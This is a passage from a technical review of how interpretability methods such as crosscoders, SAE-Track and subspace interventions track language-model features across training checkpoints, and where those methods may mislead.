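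A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle-layer output of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. If $x_c$ is the activation vector for a token at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}} f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}.$$

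The vector $f$ contains the strengths of 16,384 features, most of them zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrix $W^{c}_{\text{dec}}$, which turns these strengths back into an activation vector. A feature can therefore point in a different direction at each checkpoint, and it is effectively absent from any checkpoint where its column in the matrix is close to zero.

Column lengths show where a feature is present, not whether it matters. To measure that, Bayazit and colleagues used sentences with a correct and an incorrect next word, such as a singular and a plural verb. They computed

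$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

before and after setting one feature to zero. The change in $m$ is the feature's indirect effect. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, so that $m=-1.10$. If both probabilities become 0.4 without the feature, $m$ rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. The feature was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, which is cheaper than removing every feature in turn.

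The relative indirect effect is one checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

They calculated it for Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. They chose these checkpoints by looking for changes in the activations and in agreement accuracy, which rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion.

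| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for particular tokens are gradually replaced by more general ones. The "-ists" and plural-noun features fit this conclusion. The "man" feature seems to stop mattering and then matter again, which might be a real change or might reflect another feature temporarily serving the same function.

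The ratio omits the size and sign of an effect. Two effects of 0.001 give shares of one half each, and so do two effects of 1. An effect of +1 at one checkpoint and −1 at another also gives one half each, even though the feature went from helping to hurting. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, which makes tiny effects less of a problem. Reporting the signed effects alongside the ratios would show both size and sign.

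### Continuity that comes from the dictionary

The crosscoder's formula gives each feature a single strength per token, shared by all checkpoints. This could make the model's development look more continuous than it was. Suppose an early checkpoint represents "vans" as plural but not "mice", while the final checkpoint represents both as plural. The final checkpoint's activations can switch on the plural feature for "mice", and the crosscoder then adds that feature to the early checkpoint's reconstruction too. Training penalises this error but doesn't rule it out. The crosscoder might instead use separate features for "vans" and "mice", which would make a single widening category look like an old feature and a new one.

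These examples follow from the formula and are not reported failures. Even for early activations, the crosscoders' reconstructions mostly increased the model's loss by less than 0.2. But a good overall reconstruction can hide errors on particular words. A useful null model would pair each early activation vector with the later vector for an unrelated token. Any features the crosscoder still shared between checkpoints would then come from the method.

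Xu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, present a different approach, SAE-Track, which trains a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint. Each autoencoder after the first starts from the previous one's weights and needs only about a twentieth as many training steps as the first. They applied SAE-Track to the residual stream of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

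Features for single tokens were present from the start, while features for broader concepts formed later and then settled. Individual features followed three patterns. Some kept responding to the same token, some moved to another token or to a concept, and some began as noise and became coherent.

Token features at the first checkpoint are not evidence of learning, since even a random network's activations depend on the current token. Deciding whether a feature stayed the same also requires judgement. Xu and colleagues give "firm" as an example of a stable feature. At first, its strongest examples included both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end they all concerned companies, so the feature seems to have narrowed to one meaning of the same token.

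SAE-Track builds in continuity by starting each dictionary's training from the previous dictionary's weights. If several dictionaries fit a checkpoint about equally well, training will tend to find one close to the previous dictionary. Xu and colleagues justify this with a proof that activations change little in one training step if the learning rate is small enough, but they acknowledge that real training may not meet this condition. Pythia's later checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the total change between them is 1,000 times larger.

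One control would be to initialize the autoencoder for one seed with the weights of the autoencoder for another. Different seeds need not use the same directions, so features that seem to persist between them may do so because of the autoencoder's starting weights. Training the series of autoencoders backwards from the last checkpoint would also show which features depend on the order in which the autoencoders are trained.

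Bernas and colleagues tried a third way to connect checkpoints, learning a map from an early checkpoint's component amounts to those of the final model. They then used the result to replace the final model's MLP outputs. The median squared error was 100.6 percent of the variance, slightly worse than predicting the mean. Accuracy fell by 2.68 percentage points, and the damage was almost the same whether the amounts came from the earliest checkpoint or the next-to-last one. These results provide little evidence that individual components persisted.

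### The dispute over subspace interventions

Interventions can also mislead. One common method runs a model on two inputs and swaps the part of their activation vectors that lies in a chosen subspace. If the swap changes the output as expected, researchers conclude that the subspace carries the relevant information. In distributed alignment search, they train the subspace so that the swap has the expected effect. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods can produce "interpretability illusions".

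A small example shows how a successful swap can mislead. Suppose an activation vector has three coordinates, $(a, b, c)$, and the model's output is $c + 3b$. The vector is $(1, 0, 1)$ for positive inputs and $(-1, 0, -1)$ for negative inputs. The output doesn't depend on $a$, and $b is always zero, so only $c$ determines the output. Replacing the positive input's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with the negative input's changes the vector to $(0, -1, 1)$ and the output from 1 to −2. The swap reverses the answer even though the model normally makes no use of this direction, because it gives $b$ a value that it never has on real inputs.

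Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

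The dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion, but agreeing on a definition would not make every successful swap trustworthy. In the example, comparing the altered vector with real activations would reveal the problem, because $b=-1$ lies outside their range. Bernas and colleagues note that masked reconstructions can also move a vector away from states the model normally produces, so the same check is useful there.

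Studies that learn a new subspace at each checkpoint need a further control. The search may succeed more often at later checkpoints simply because there are more ways to change the network's output. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement comes from the search itself by repeating it with shuffled labels at every checkpoint and testing each subspace on new inputs.
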